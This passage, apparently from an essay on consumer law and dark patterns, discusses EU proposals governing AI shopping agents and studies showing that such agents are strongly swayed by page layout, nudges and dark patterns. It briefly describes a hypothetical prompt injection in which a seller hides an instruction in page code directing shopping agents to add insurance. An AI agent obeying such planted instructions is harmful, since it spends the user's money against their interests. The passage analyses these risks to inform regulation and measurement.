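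Finally, the legal standard gives no error rates. A judge may find that a practice is likely to mislead without saying whether it misleads 30% of buyers or 70%, so a learner cannot calculate an error rate from the finding.

Experiments can supply the missing numbers once the law, or someone else, has specified the comparison. In the Commission's 2022 study, dark patterns raised the rate of inconsistent choices among participants who were not hurried from 37.8% to 47.3%. With β at 1, this increase is equivalent to a framing term of about 0.39. Applying that figure to loans would be a mistake, because it comes from a few designs for an imaginary entertainment service, and the invented insurance example requires a term almost six times as large. But the same method would work for loans if researchers ran the experiment. This objection is therefore the easiest to meet, though meeting it requires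 new measurements for each kind of practice.

### Software that buys for people

Both models assume that a person looks at an offer and chooses. AI agents that shop on someone's behalf complicate that assumption, because the purchase depends on the person's instructions, the agent's tendencies and the seller's page.

Busch argued in 2025 that EU lawmakers needed to adapt consumer law to transactions carried out by machines (reported in Tamim, 2025, *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*). The Commission addresses this in Articles 26 and 27 of the proposal, and its impact assessment refers to his work. According to Dolejš, the rules would apply to automated systems, meaning software that can make decisions and act with legal effect without human intervention. This definition is separate from the one in the EU's AI Act, so it may also cover simple shopping tools that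 follow fixed rules. A system would be covered even if its user approves every purchase.

A company that offers such a system would have to provide clear controls. On first use, the consumer would have to choose how much freedom to give it:

- The consumer confirms every contract that the agent proposes.
- The consumer confirms only some contracts, according to criteria such as a maximum price.
- The agent concludes contracts without asking.

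The company would have to send the consumer a lasting record of this choice, and the consumer could change the choice at any time. Before each request for approval, the agent would have to state basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. Busch thinks this information duty should keep AI agents from becoming "double agents". He also welcomes the rules for filling a gap left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Sibony and colleagues, however, leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

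In the insurance example, suppose the borrower lets her agent accept anything under €50 without asking, and the first monthly premium is €40. The agent can then accept the loan and the insurance within the same second. dig.watch's *The future of agentic AI*, which discusses a paper by British regulators, uses the term "action bundling" for an agent combining steps that would normally be separate decisions, which makes it doubtful whether the person's consent still means much. A seven-day gap would not help this borrower either, unless the agent had to consult her at the end of it.

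The €50 limit is the only thing she chose. If the agent makes 200 purchases under it, a preference learner has 200 records of one decision, and a careless limit affects all of them. Purchases that she approves one by one are better evidence of her preferences, but an approval shows only that she found the agent's suggestion acceptable, since she may never have seen the alternatives.

It is also unclear how the average consumer test would apply to a page that only software reads. The Directive's definition of a transactional decision and the proposed ban on manipulative interfaces, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes it, both refer to consumers. Suppose a seller hides an instruction in the page's code for shopping agents to add the insurance. The seller has not deceived any person in the ordinary sense. A court could reason that the consumer acts through the agent, so misleading the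 agent distorts the consumer's decision. That seems the better interpretation, because otherwise a seller could avoid the law by deceiving the software instead.

Experiments suggest that AI shopping agents have many biases that sellers could exploit. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly varied the position, price, ratings and labels of its products. All the models tested favoured the top row of the page, but they preferred different columns. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose those that the platform endorsed. A seller could win a substantially larger share of sales by having another AI system make small changes to a product's description to appeal to these models.

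In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues let agents acting for customers deal with agents acting for businesses in a simulated market. The customers' agents strongly tended to accept the first proposal, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. People also take shortcuts when they shop, but a person who hires the first plumber to reply at least saves some time. An agent saves very little, because it can compare twenty replies in moments.

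Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) compared language models with people in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*. Both chose between options after paying to uncover information about them. Default settings, suggestions and highlighted information influenced the models much more than they influenced people. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their choices but did not remove this sensitivity.

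*DECEPTICON* (2025) reports the most awkward result for the noise models. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang tested web agents on 700 tasks containing dark patterns, which steered the agents to the outcome their designers wanted in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were more susceptible. A modeller who assigned a higher β to more capable agents would therefore have given the most weight to the choices that the dark patterns had distorted most.

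Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents people use now. Under the timetable that Busch and colleagues give, the proposed rules might not bind companies fully until 2030, after many more generations of agents. The underlying problem is likely to last longer, because millions of people can use copies of the same agent, and the copies share its biases. If an agent favours the top row, its purchases for a million users will all be biased towards that row, whereas a million shoppers choosing for themselves would make some different mistakes.

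One advantage of studying agents is that a researcher can repeat an agent's first encounter with an offer. This is impossible with a person, so courts have to imagine the average consumer's reaction. The researcher can run the agent a thousand times on the lender's page and a thousand times on a version that presents the insurance separately, with identical instructions and no memory of earlier runs. The difference in its choices between the two versions measures how much the presentation affects that agent. To learn whether the borrower wanted the insurance, the researcher would still have to ask her, and to choose how and when to ask.
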